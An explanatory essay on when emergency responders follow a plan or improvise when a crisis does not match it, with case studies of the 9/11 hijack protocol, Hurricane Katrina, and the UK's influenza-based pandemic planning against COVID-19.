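# Following the plan or improvising when a crisis is not the one planned for

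## What counts as a plan, what counts as improvisation, and how can a plan fail to fit?

Governments, companies and emergency services write emergency plans so that people will know what to do when there is little time to think. A plan describes a crisis that its writers could foresee, but the actual crisis often differs. Responders then have to choose between following the plan and working out something else on the spot. Disaster researchers have argued over that choice for decades.

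The United States had a plan for hijackings on the morning of September 11, 2001. The pilot would report the hijacking by radio or by setting the transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's identity to air traffic control, to code 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) headquarters, where a coordinator would ask the Pentagon for an escort. Once the Office of the Secretary of Defense approved, the order would go down the military chain of command, and a fighter would take off to follow five miles behind the airliner and monitor it. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement, lists three assumptions behind this plan: the aircraft would be easy to identify, there would be time to go through both the FAA and military chains of command, and the hijackers would not be planning to crash.

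All three were false. The hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the four aircraft. The controller responsible for American Airlines Flight 11 recognized a hijacking only when he heard a hijacker's voice on the radio. Managers at the FAA's Boston Center notified their superiors as the protocol required, but also bypassed it by contacting the military's northeastern air defense sector directly at 8:37. The commander there asked for authority to launch fighters, and his general told him to go ahead and they would get permission later. These shortcuts saved time, but the fighters still did not intercept the plane. The order to launch came at 8:46, the same minute Flight 11 struck the North Tower, and the sector's staff did not know where to send the fighters because they could not find the airliner on radar. The military had nine minutes of warning before the crash, the most it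 got for any of the four aircraft.

The hijack protocol was a *plan*, a document written before a crisis that sets out who will do what, with which resources and on which assumptions. A *playbook* is a short operational plan that ties named triggers to named actions and decision-makers. A *trigger* is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts an action or a review of the plan, as code 7500 would have done. A plan's actions depend on *planning assumptions*, which are statements about the future threat or the available response. When one proves false, there is a *misfit* between the plan and the crisis.

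*Improvisation* means devising or recombining actions during the crisis because the prepared ones are missing or do not fit. *When Plans Meet Reality* (Rannene, Olivier-Maget and colleagues, 2025), a paper on industrial accidents, quotes an older definition from organization studies, "the deliberate fusion of the design and execution of a novel production". The word "deliberate" excludes responders who depart from the plan out of ignorance or forgetfulness. The same literature treats improvisation as a matter of degree: an action is more improvised the less time passes between working it out and carrying it out. By that measure, the general who launched first and sought permission later was improvising much more than a team that stops for an hour to draft new orders.

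In *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues call the middle of this range "spontaneous planning", a semi-formal review of problems and possible solutions while the disaster is under way. Gutierrez (2019), in *Flexibility in Emergency Management*, looked for it in two disasters and concluded that it occurs, and that how visible it is depends on how fast the hazard strikes, how far it reaches and how many organizations take part. Two cases cannot establish much about how those factors work, but they suggest that "plan or improvise" is too coarse a description of what responders do.

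### The document and the activity

The best-known remark on the subject is Dwight Eisenhower's "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Eisenhower Library places it in his speech of November 14, 1957, to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference, a gathering of civilian executives who would have taken government posts in a national emergency. He told his audience that he had heard the line long before in the Army.

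The blog post *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reprints the passage around Eisenhower's remark, beginning with his story about maps. Before the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth taught with maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought it silly to study French battlefields and brought in maps of places where Americans might really fight, including Gettysburg and the area around Leavenworth. About two years later, American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower concluded that an emergency is by definition unexpected and will not unfold as planned. He said the first step is therefore to discard the plans and start again, but that people who have not been planning cannot start intelligently.

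The half about planning has held up better than the half about plans. Some emergencies can be foreseen. Researchers had described a flooded New Orleans in print before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. Tricia Wachtendorf and James Kendra, disaster researchers associated with the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, argue in an essay on Katrina for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) that a plan that covers the predictable part of a disaster is useful even when the rest is a surprise, because it frees people and time to deal with the surprise.

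Besides a written plan, planning produces working relationships, training, and stocks of equipment. New York drew on these after the September 11 attack destroyed its emergency operations center at 7 World Trade Center, a loss that no contingency plan covered. Agencies set up a substitute in the Police Academy library and later moved it to a pier on the Hudson River, where the city had scheduled a bioterrorism drill for September 12. Wachtendorf and Kendra attribute the speed of this work to frequent exercises and to relationships the agencies had built, particularly while preparing for the Y2K computer problem.

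New Orleans, by contrast, had a very detailed hurricane plan, with sections on evacuation and shelter, but could not carry it out, as McEntire and colleagues note. The comparison is only suggestive, because New York lost a group of buildings while most of the city still functioned, whereas New Orleans was largely under water. The SSRC essay also relied on early press accounts, whose accuracy it treated as provisional.

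### Three kinds of improvisation

Kendra and Wachtendorf divide improvisation into three kinds, based on how much of an earlier capacity it keeps. *Reproductive* improvisation recreates a capacity that responders had and lost. *Adaptive* improvisation alters an existing capacity to meet a changed demand. *Creative* improvisation produces a capacity that responders had no sufficient model for.

The response in New York in September 2001 offers an example of each kind, although the SSRC essay that describes it does not sort the events this way. The rebuilt operations center was reproductive, since everyone involved knew what such a center was for and what belonged in it. Debris removal was closer to adaptive. The city had no plan for a job so complex, and organizations with little part in earlier planning took it on through their usual networks of contractors. The evacuation of Lower Manhattan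 by water was creative. The harbor community had no plan for a mass evacuation, yet ferries, tugs and dinner-cruise boats carried off hundreds of thousands of people. Some crews came unasked, and others answered a Coast Guard call for all available boats. The line between adaptive and creative improvisation is not sharp. Ferries carry passengers every day, so one could also describe the evacuation as a very large adaptation.

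In *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, Kendra and Wachtendorf say that planning deals with what ought to be done, and improvisation with what needs to be done once the event is under way. They regard improvisation as a separate capacity that people can have or lack, and they object to the view, often held by emergency managers, that it shows somebody failed to plan. They also complain that even scholars who value improvisation tend to rank it below planning. They cite the sociologist Kathleen Tierney's suggestion that an event requiring no improvisation is probably not a disaster. This is a useful response to the habit of blaming planners, but it is partly a matter of definition. If every disaster involves improvisation, investigators can't judge the planning by whether people improvised, and have to ask what they improvised and why they needed to.

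Improvising also has drawbacks. *Creativity in Emergency Response After The World Trade Center Attack*, also from the Disaster Research Center, warns that it can bring a random element into a response and cause tension inside an organization. Other people rely on each responder to be where the plan put them. Rannene and colleagues add that improvisation carries significant risks when it results from poor preparation, and cite the Pedrógão fire in Portugal as a case that showed its limits. In a small example of the problem, Boston Center's staff sought help on September 11 from an alert site in Atlantic City, unaware that the military had phased it out.

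### Command and control against problem-solving

The disagreement over improvisation rests on an older one about how people behave in disasters. Russell Dynes, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, argued in 1994 that emergency planners had borrowed a military model, now usually called *command and control*. Planners who follow this model assume that a disaster creates social chaos, in which the public will panic, loot or wait helplessly and reports from outside official channels will be unreliable. They also assume that order will return only when a central authority takes charge and everyone follows standard procedures. On these assumptions, improvisation is part of the disorder.

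Dynes proposed a *problem-solving* model instead. He argued that disasters damage communities without dissolving them, and that most people go on acting sensibly in the roles they already have. So he thought planners should let everyday authority carry over into the emergency rather than invent an artificial chain of command, and should focus on coordinating the many groups that will act anyway. His colleague E. L. Quarantelli, who saw a plan as a general road map rather than a script, distinguished planning for disasters from managing them. Planners can be methodical and have no serious deadline, while managers must decide under pressure with incomplete and changing information, so good planning does not automatically lead to good management.

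Most disaster sociologists now favor the second model. In *Planning to improvise*, Gary Webb and François-Régis Chevreau complain that crisis planners still favor centralized control, despite decades of research on how much effective responses owe to improvised roles and newly formed groups. Elsewhere the question is still open. Rannene and colleagues report that people in industries with strict safety rules, such as chemical processing, fear that improvisation will mean losing structure and control.

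The two camps are partly answering different questions. Evidence that crowds rarely panic undermines the case for commanding the public, but it has little bearing on whether a plant operator should try an untested valve sequence, where a wrong guess may start a chain of further accidents. Both camps are also more confident than the evidence warrants. McEntire and colleagues, who sympathize with the sociologists, concede that most studies of disaster planning rely on interviews with individual emergency managers or on anecdotes about what worked.

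Some plans would be of little help under either model. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described "fantasy documents", plans that organizations produce to persuade an audience that they have a danger under control. These plans contain few realistic actions and no means of carrying them out. McEntire and colleagues discuss them alongside the "paper plan syndrome", in which officials persuade themselves that they are ready because they have a plan, and neglect the training and equipment it would need. Failure alone does not prove that a plan was a fantasy document, because an honest and well-supplied plan can fail too. An outsider can judge a plan more fairly before a crisis, by checking whether the people and supplies it names exist and whether anyone has rehearsed with them.

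### Five kinds of misfit

Even a serious plan can fail to fit the crisis that occurs. This can happen in five ways, which need different repairs.

| Kind of misfit | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong threat | The United Kingdom's pandemic strategy was a strategy for influenza, and in 2020 the country faced a coronavirus. |
| Wrong scale | Federal officials underestimated both Katrina's strength and the shortage of local resources, by press accounts that the SSRC essay cites. |
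| Wrong objective | The hijack protocol of 2001 called for a fighter to follow and observe an aircraft that somebody needed to stop. |
| Missing capability | BP planned to skim spilled oil off the sea; in the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, McEntire and colleagues recount, engineers had to devise a way to cap a well far below the surface. |
| Conditions that disable the responders | Katrina destroyed the Coast Guard's own staging station at Gulfport, Mississippi. |

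When a plan underestimates the scale of a crisis, the planned actions can still be sound, and responders mainly need more of everything, sooner. Responders tend to notice a missing capability quickly, because they reach for a tool and it is not there. A wrong objective is harder to notice. If a fighter had taken up its position five miles behind Flight 11, everyone involved would have complied with the protocol, and the airliner would still have hit the tower. When the crisis disables the responders, the instructions may be correct but nobody can follow them. After Katrina, the failure of communications also kept local officials from learning what they lacked, so they could not make the specific requests that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was waiting for.

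Several kinds of misfit can occur in one event, and a plan rarely fails in every part. On September 11 the hijack protocol was wrong about both the threat and the objective, but controllers' ordinary skill at moving other traffic out of an aircraft's path was as useful as on any other day. Responders who discover a misfit therefore have to decide which part of the plan it affects.

### Two opposite errors

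They can get that decision wrong in two ways. One is to keep a plan that no longer fits. During the Katrina response, according to reports in the SSRC essay, truck drivers carrying ice for FEMA reached their destinations, then waited for the agency's help and phoned the head office for advice when they could have unloaded. The other is to drop a plan that does fit. This error is harder to detect, because nobody can observe how the abandoned plan would have performed. Eisenhower's story includes a mild peacetime example, though he did not tell it for that purpose. The reformers at Leavenworth threw out maps of the ground where the Army was about to fight.

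Precautions against one error tend to make the other more likely. An organization that punishes every departure from procedure will have more trucks standing idle, while one that lets people depart from it freely will more often abandon a plan that was working. Better information about whether the plan fits would reduce both errors, but there is very little of it in the opening minutes of a crisis. When Boston Center telephoned to report a hijacked aircraft heading for New York, the air defense sector first had to ask whether the call was real or part of an exercise.

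## Why did influenza plans fit COVID-19 so poorly?

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed that the United Kingdom was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Its only national pandemic plan was the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011). The virus that arrived in early 2020 was a coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19. In *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

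Influenza plans fit COVID-19 poorly partly because the viruses are different. But some of the assumptions that failed in 2020 would also have served the country badly in a severe influenza pandemic, because they were about what the government was trying to achieve.

### What the department assumed in 2011

The Department of Health planned for a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the single severe but plausible version of a risk that UK planners used to decide how much to prepare. Its modellers studied the pandemic and seasonal influenza of the twentieth century and concluded that up to half the population might have symptoms, in one or more waves lasting 15 weeks, and that up to 2.5% of those with symptoms might die if no treatment worked. Hallett applied these figures to the 2020 population of about 67 million, which gives up to 33.5 million people ill and 837,500 dead. The 2.5% death rate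 matches the department's estimate for the 1918 pandemic and is at least six times its estimates for those in 1957 and 1968.

Local planners did not have to prepare for the full figure, because the department thought that so infectious a virus was unlikely to be so deadly as well, though it could not say how unlikely. It asked them to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, possibly within 15 weeks, with perhaps half of them in the worst three. In the worst case, according to a government planning paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), about 1.2 million people might need hospital care, and 20% to 40% of the workforce might be absent at the peak. Up to 750,000 people might die outside hospital, and their bodies would have to be stored, transported and disposed of.

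The Department of Health expected pandemic influenza to spread too fast for anyone to stop it. People usually develop influenza symptoms two or three days after infection, and the department expected small clusters of cases around the country within one or two weeks of the virus's arrival. It therefore advised planners not to rely on local measures to "buy time".

This view shaped the order of the response, which had five phases: Detection, Assessment, Treatment, Escalation and Recovery. During Assessment, health officials would look for cases, ask sick people to isolate themselves and give antiviral drugs to close or vulnerable contacts. That phase would end when there was sustained transmission in the community, meaning cases that nobody could link to an earlier case. Officials would then focus mainly on treatment. Schools might close locally, but trying to halt the virus would be "a waste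 of public health resources and capacity".

The UK kept a stockpile of antivirals and antibiotics large enough for a severe pandemic. Manufacturers would need at least four to six months to supply a vaccine, but the first wave of influenza might last only three to five months, so the vaccine would probably come too late for most of it. Until then, antivirals would be the main medical way to prevent deaths.

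Ministers would advise the public and presume that people followed the advice voluntarily, with legal compulsion as a last resort. Healthy people would carry on with their normal lives for as long as possible. The department's illustration of the economic damage therefore included the cost of sickness but not the cost of trying to stop the disease. If half of all employees were ill at some point, and each missed about 3.5% of a working year, a £1.6 trillion economy would lose about £28 billion.

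### The assumptions against the virus

The table compares these assumptions with the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, which the UK faced in early 2020. The *serial interval* is the time between one person's first symptoms and those of someone they infect. A short interval leaves little time to find contacts before they infect others.

| Feature | Influenza planning | SARS-CoV-2 | Source of the mismatch |
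|---|---|---|---|
| Serial interval | About three days for influenza; the department expected spread too rapid to contain | About five days | The virus, though the difference made containment easier |
| Spread without symptoms | Possible from people with few symptoms or none | Common, including in the days before symptoms began | Small, since planners had allowed for it |
| Severity | Up to 2.5% of people with symptoms would die | About 0.7% to 1.2% of infected people died | The virus, which was less deadly than the planned one |
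| Drugs | A national stockpile of influenza antivirals | Influenza antivirals did not work; the first drug shown to reduce deaths was a steroid, dexamethasone, in June 2020 | The virus |
| Vaccine | At least four to six months after scientists isolated the virus | UK vaccinations began in December 2020, eleven months after the genome's publication | Mostly the virus |
| Contact tracing | Useful for the first cases only | Useful for longer, if a country could do it quickly and on a large scale | Mostly the objective |
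| Restrictions | Voluntary, with normal life continuing where possible | A legally enforced order to stay at home from March 2020 | The objective |

The loss of the antivirals did the most damage because the plan for the first wave depended on them. Without them, the department was left mainly with hygiene advice, some local school closures, and whatever care an overloaded health service could give. The vaccine was also further away than planners had hoped, so the country had to rely on these limited measures for longer.

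The longer serial interval of COVID-19, by contrast, gave contact tracers more time than they would have had with influenza, although they lost some of it because people could spread the virus before feeling ill. In this respect COVID-19 fell between influenza and SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), the coronavirus disease of 2002 and 2003. Hallett records 8,096 cases of SARS worldwide and no widespread infection without symptoms, so health workers could find most carriers by looking for sick people.

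The scale of the crisis was within what the department had planned for. Official figures put UK deaths involving COVID-19 at about 225,000 by June 2023, but that was after lockdowns and vaccination. A fairer comparison is with an epidemic that nobody tried to limit. If 90% of the population had caught the original virus, the fatality ratios in the table imply between 400,000 and 710,000 deaths. This estimate is crude, and overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the number, but it is below the 837,500 deaths in the influenza scenario. The UK's planners had considered a death toll of about that size or larger, but had few means of reducing it.

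### Planning for the deaths

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that the strategy rested on a "flawed doctrine" because it was designed to deal with a disaster rather than prevent one. He considered this a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. Hancock had an interest in blaming a document he inherited, and Hallett points out that he had been responsible for it since July 2018. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was still sensible to have a plan for when all else failed.

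A convention for calculating worst-case figures probably contributed to the error. The figures left out the effect of any response, because nobody could know in advance how well a countermeasure would work against an unknown virus. This is a reasonable way to measure a threat, but it becomes misleading when officials use the same figures to decide what to buy and build. If they take every death as given, they see a need for mortuary space but not for laboratories that could prevent some of the deaths. John Edmunds, who models epidemics at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, traced the failure of doctrine to this unmitigated scenario. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017, had been warning since 2013 that officials made too little use of the national risk assessment to decide how to prevent emergencies, and told the inquiry that he had begun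 to sound like "a broken record".

Governments had two broad alternatives to letting the epidemic run. Under *mitigation*, a government uses limited measures to delay and lower the peak so that hospitals can cope, but accepts that a similar number of people will eventually catch the disease. Under *suppression*, it acts strongly enough to make infections fall, and most people avoid infection at least for a time. Which is better depends on the virus and on how soon a drug or vaccine is likely. The Department of Health called the effect of mitigation "not certain" and did not discuss suppression.

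Preparing for influenza did not require this choice, since American planners prepared for the same disease and considered it worth slowing. In 2007, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidance for slowing transmission in communities during an influenza pandemic, before a vaccine was ready. In the most severe pandemics, schools would close for up to 12 weeks, people living with a sick person would stay at home voluntarily, and adults would reduce contact at work and in public. American planners did not plan for a general order to stay at home either, and having the guidance did not guarantee that anyone would use it well in 2020.

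British planners had not considered suppression, so nobody had worked out what it would cost. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that his department had made no plans for asking the whole population to stay at home for months. He said he knew of no Western finance ministry that had, and that nobody thought such a policy possible until China adopted it. GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020. A government board later attributed the fall partly to lockdown and called the lack of any full assessment of such measures a significant gap. Hallett accepts that lockdown should be a last resort. She objects that ministers had to consider it for the first time during the emergency, without having studied its side effects or the measures that might make it unnecessary.

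### The gap between two programmes

The UK had considered infectious diseases other than influenza, but only as small outbreaks. Its national risk assessments contained two worst-case scenarios for human disease. In the 2019 edition, pandemic influenza would make 32.8 million people ill and kill 820,000, while an "emerging infectious disease" would cause 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. The health department had based the smaller scenario entirely on SARS, although its expert advisory committee had cautioned in 2013 that the committee could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an event like SARS.

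Diseases in the smaller category came under NHS England's separate programme for *high consequence infectious diseases*. These typically kill a large share of the people who catch them, can be hard to detect quickly, and may have no effective treatment. Contact tracing and isolation were routine for these diseases, and the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring such an outbreak under control. Officials expected tracing to work on a disease that infected a few thousand people, and had ruled it out for one that infected millions. They had not considered that tracing might still be worthwhile for a disease that could infect millions.

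COVID-19 spread on the scale of the influenza scenario but required the methods of the other programme. The senior civil servant at the health department told the inquiry that the two programmes ran "in parallel". Hallett found no adequate explanation for the separation. She argues that if officials had planned for both kinds of disease together, they could have made the routine system for testing, tracing and isolating ready to expand. The separation also left gaps in planning for border screening and quarantine.

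Even the plan for small outbreaks may not have existed. Successive risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the inquiry asked for it repeatedly and never received it. The inquiry instead received an interim SARS plan from 2003, which one health agency had written for its own part of the response, and an interim plan from 2014 for MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome, another coronavirus disease), marked for internal use by another agency. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

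Officials accepted the gap because they believed that influenza plans would work for other diseases, a belief they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They were partly right, because any severe respiratory pandemic will fill hospitals and keep staff at home, and much of the preparation for those effects is the same whatever the virus. But preparations that depend on how the disease spreads or which drugs treat it do not transfer in the same way. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that the assumption "did not work out well in practice".

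The 2011 strategy said that plans should be "flexible and adaptable for a wide range of scenarios". It suggested that planners could adapt them to another infectious disease, such as SARS "in health care settings", which would spread quite differently. But it did not explain how to adapt them, who would decide to do so or what equipment this would require. Nobody revised the strategy before COVID-19 arrived. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett said that the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and in the end abandoned it. That does not settle whether abandoning it was the mistake. The government formally replaced it with a general pandemic strategy in March 2026.

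In Hallett's view, a larger coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable because SARS and MERS had both appeared within the previous two decades. She rejects the argument of some witnesses who defended the planners by calling COVID-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Her table of past pandemics also supports her, though she does not press the point. It lists the cause of the pandemic that began in 1889 as uncertain, either influenza or a coronavirus that now causes common colds.

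A better defence is that planners cannot prepare in detail for everything. Katharine Hammond, who led the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said it lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Experts across the Western world had also advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. These points justify giving influenza most of the effort, but they don't justify having no pandemic-scale scenario for any other virus. Adding one for a coronavirus would have cost little compared with what the government spent after March 2020.

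### An earlier misfit, in 2009

The UK's pandemic plans had already failed to match a pandemic once, even though that one was influenza. During the 2000s British planners worried mainly that H5N1, a bird flu, would begin to spread easily between people and cause severe illness and many deaths. In 2009 a different strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", caused a pandemic instead. Most cases were fairly mild, and doctors recorded less influenza in the community than in the bad winter of 1999/2000. The official UK death toll was 457. But some children, younger adults and pregnant women became gravely ill, and intensive care units came under pressure.

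A trigger in the earlier plan also failed. Local responders were to move from one stage to the next as the World Health Organization (WHO) announced its global phases, but the UK was well into its first wave by the time the WHO declared a pandemic. London, the West Midlands and Glasgow had been under extreme pressure before parts of north-west England and Northern Ireland had any cases. The Department of Health concluded that global phases were no use for timing a local response and replaced them with indicators from inside the UK, including the one for community transmission.

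Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response for the government in 2010, worried that people might read the reasonable worst case as a prediction. She mainly recommended that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep the response proportionate to the risk. The department acknowledged that many people had taken "reasonable" to mean "likely", and then added a table of responses for pandemics of low, moderate and high impact.

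The new strategy was therefore flexible about severity, where the old one had failed, but it was still a strategy for influenza, with influenza drugs, at every level. Planners had corrected the mismatch they had just experienced, and the next pandemic departed from their assumptions in a different way. The table was also vague. For the worst level, it said that hospitals would be able to provide only emergency services. Hallett complains that this told responders what to expect but not what to do.

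BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, an analysis of the inquiry's findings, offers a simpler account: the mild 2009 outbreak gave the country a false sense of security and led to a strategy that expected mild effects. The strategy's text does not support the second claim. It kept the 2.5% death rate and warned that it would be "dangerous" to assume that future pandemics would resemble the one in 2009. If there was complacency, it shows more clearly in the years afterwards, when the strategy was not revised.

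### What the exercises found

The government had opportunities to discover these problems before 2020. In October 2016, Exercise Cygnus brought together national departments, the health service and local emergency planners for three days to test the response to a severe influenza pandemic. They found that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient, and that social care was one of the weakest points. The exercise led to 22 recommendations. BBC News reports that officials planned to make the changes by 2018 but had completed only eight by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken up some of the effort.

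Cygnus could not have exposed the gap in the strategy, because its organizers set it seven weeks into the outbreak. By then the virus was everywhere, so the players had to manage the consequences, not decide whether to try to contain it. An exercise of this kind can show that a plan lacks staff or beds, but it doesn't test whether the plan has the right objective.

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a comparable exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, travelers brought a new influenza virus from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. By the end, 110 million Americans had fallen ill and 586,000 had died. During the exercise, federal agencies disagreed about which of them was in charge, and states were unsure how to ask for supplies. The exercise also showed that the country could not quickly manufacture enough protective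 equipment. These weaknesses were not specific to influenza, and they all reappeared in 2020.

Preparing for the wrong virus explains only part of what went wrong. The Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exercises both simulated influenza, yet they exposed problems that also mattered when the coronavirus came. Where officials had not fixed those problems, the resulting failures came from neglect, and a more accurate forecast would not have prevented them.

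The UK had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, was a discussion exercise about an outbreak of MERS in England. Participants asked for a study of quarantine and self-isolation for people who had been exposed, a system for collecting data on contacts, and a plan for taking samples from people in the community. They also wanted a briefing on how South Korea had responded in 2015, when a single infected traveler started a large outbreak in its hospitals.

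The influenza strategy lacked these capabilities, among others. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had drawn similar lessons from real outbreaks of SARS and MERS, and planned testing and tracing systems that they could expand quickly. The UK did this work only for small outbreaks, and it entered 2020 without a system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could scale up. Duncan Selbie, chief executive of Public Health England, which had run Exercise Alice, told the inquiry that he had never planned for mass testing or pressed the government to set it up.

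## Was the mistake in 2020 following the plan or abandoning it?

On March 23, 2020, the British government ordered people to stay at home, which its only pandemic strategy had not proposed. California had issued the first statewide order in the United States four days earlier, and most other states soon did the same, as Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025) recounts. Many critics think these governments misused their plans. Some say officials followed a bad plan for too long, and others say they panicked and abandoned a good one.

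### The rival readings

In her first report, Hallett found that the British government never properly tested its 2011 strategy, because it took a new and untried approach when the virus arrived. Mark Woolhouse, the Edinburgh epidemiologist, told her that lockdown was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines on when to use it and no clear idea of what it would achieve. Hancock said the government had dropped the strategy because it was "woefully inadequate". He blamed its "flawed doctrine", so on his account the mistake was having such a strategy, and abandoning it was the remedy. Hallett gives him little credit for abandoning it, because by then it was too late to prepare anything better.

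Hallett also thinks parts of the strategy were worth keeping. She commends its objectives, which included limiting harm to society and the economy as well as to health, and its principle that a response should be proportionate. But she complains that nobody had worked out which measures would be proportionate to which disease. She warns that a government in that position may overreact or underreact without being able to tell.

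Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton University, argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025), a book mainly about the United States, that governments erred by abandoning their plans. They argue that planners before 2020 had serious doubts about closures, quarantines and similar measures. Macedo told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that in 2019 WHO had stressed the uncertainty around all of these measures. Governments then imposed restrictions "more sweeping and disruptive" than any in earlier Western pandemic plans, according to a passage of the book quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. Lee told Princeton SPIA (2025), the university's school of public affairs, that governments copied Wuhan in a domino effect and "threw out their pre-pandemic work" in a panic, without weighing risks against benefits. According to Harvard Gazette's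 *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025), Macedo and Lee find that the restrictions did significant damage, and they find no evidence that the restrictions lowered death rates.

The claim about death rates needs its own evidence. A government can make a decision badly, without considering the downsides, and still save lives. Even if officials did set aside earlier doubts, that does not show that heeding them would have led to a better outcome.

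Reviewers have disagreed about how much of the book to accept. Henderson, in a sympathetic review for the Cato Institute, says that the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson (no relation) and others had long thought such measures were not worthwhile, mainly because of the harm to health, livelihoods and children. The *Boston Review* critic agrees that authorities imposed some measures with little basis, such as taping off playgrounds, and often gave insincere reasons for them. But he or she doubts that all the restrictions were equally misguided, and thinks that closing indoor public spaces in spring 2020 probably protected hospitals in many countries. *Reflections and Revisionism*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that the "laptop class" Macedo and Lee blame, people who could work from home, is far more varied than they presume.

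Other American critics point to a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous new diseases. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote it in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It listed questions for officials to ask at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and the decisions that would follow. It named novel coronaviruses among the threats. When journalists revealed in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not used the playbook, officials replied that newer plans had replaced it.

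Like Macedo and Lee, these critics accuse Washington of ignoring its plans. But they thought the government should have moved sooner on testing and supplies, whereas Macedo and Lee thought it should have been more cautious about restrictions. The two complaints are compatible, since a country that tested widely in February might have needed fewer closures in April. The Niskanen Center's *Incapacitated* similarly argues that American authorities could not find outbreaks early enough to suppress them, and so had to fall back on indiscriminate closures.

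The sociologist Andrew Lakoff disputes the idea that the United States ignored its plans. He argues that officials had been planning for a pandemic for more than two decades and carried out many of those plans in the early stages of the crisis. The concepts they had prepared helped them act quickly but left them with significant blind spots.

### What WHO advised about influenza

Macedo's main example of the earlier doubts is WHO's *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures for mitigating the risk and impact* (2019), a guideline on measures other than drugs and vaccines. It reviewed the research on 18 such measures and rated the evidence for most of them as very low in quality. Good trials of hand washing and face masks showed a small effect on influenza at best. For most of the other measures, the evidence came from observational studies and computer simulations.

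Their advice depended on the severity of the pandemic. Sick people should stay at home in any pandemic, and everyone should avoid crowds in a moderate one. In a high-severity pandemic, authorities could close schools and ask the public to wear masks. They could close workplaces as a last step in "extraordinarily severe" pandemics. The experts advised against contact tracing, home quarantine for people exposed to the virus, screening of travelers and border closures, with a few narrow exceptions. None of the 18 measures was a general order for healthy people to stay at home, so Macedo and Lee are right that lockdown went beyond the guideline.

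All this advice was about influenza, and the reasons for it did not apply equally to COVID-19.

| Measure | WHO's advice in 2019 | Main reason | Did the reason hold for COVID-19? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact tracing | Not recommended in general | It needs many trained staff, and influenza spreads too quickly | Partly: it still needed the staff, but there was more time |
| Home quarantine of exposed people | Not recommended | Weak evidence, practical difficulty and risk to others in the household | Mostly, and a longer incubation period meant a longer quarantine |
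| Screening travelers | Not recommended | It misses infected people who have no symptoms | Yes |
| Closing borders | Not recommended, though small island nations might consider it | High economic cost for a short delay | The cost remained, but a delay was useful to a country that could build up testing |
| Closing schools | Possible in a severe pandemic | Children play a large part in spreading influenza | Less well, because young children did less to spread the original coronavirus |
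| Closing workplaces | Only in an extraordinarily severe pandemic | It reduces contacts, but at great cost | Yes, though officials had to judge severity from poor early data |

The evidence on contact tracing consisted entirely of simulations. In one, tracing combined with quarantine, isolation and antiviral drugs reduced the share of people infected by 40%. In another, influenza remained hard to control even when health workers traced and quarantined 90% of contacts, because so many people passed it on before they had symptoms or without ever having any. COVID-19 spread in the same way, so this objection applied to it too. The objection about time was weaker for COVID-19, which had a longer serial interval than influenza.

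WHO still gives this advice for influenza. Its new guideline, WHO (2026), suggests tracing only the first cases of an emerging strain, because the short serial interval makes wider tracing inefficient. So COVID-19 did not persuade WHO that it had been wrong about influenza. But WHO now suggests mandatory isolation of infected people in epidemics and pandemics of high or extraordinary severity, although it rates the evidence for this as very low-quality.

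School closures do not fit either account of 2020 well, because WHO's plans and the American guidance of 2007 already allowed for them. Much of the supporting evidence came from influenza outbreaks. In Hong Kong in 2009, according to a study that WHO cites, early closures reduced the average number of people each case infected from 1.7 to 1.5, and the summer holidays reduced it to 1.1. WHO also cited estimates that closing schools would cost the United Kingdom between £0.2 billion and £1.2 billion a week. Officials who closed schools in March 2020 were applying an influenza measure to a disease it suited less well. The many American school districts that kept schools closed for a year went far beyond the 12 weeks in the American guidance.

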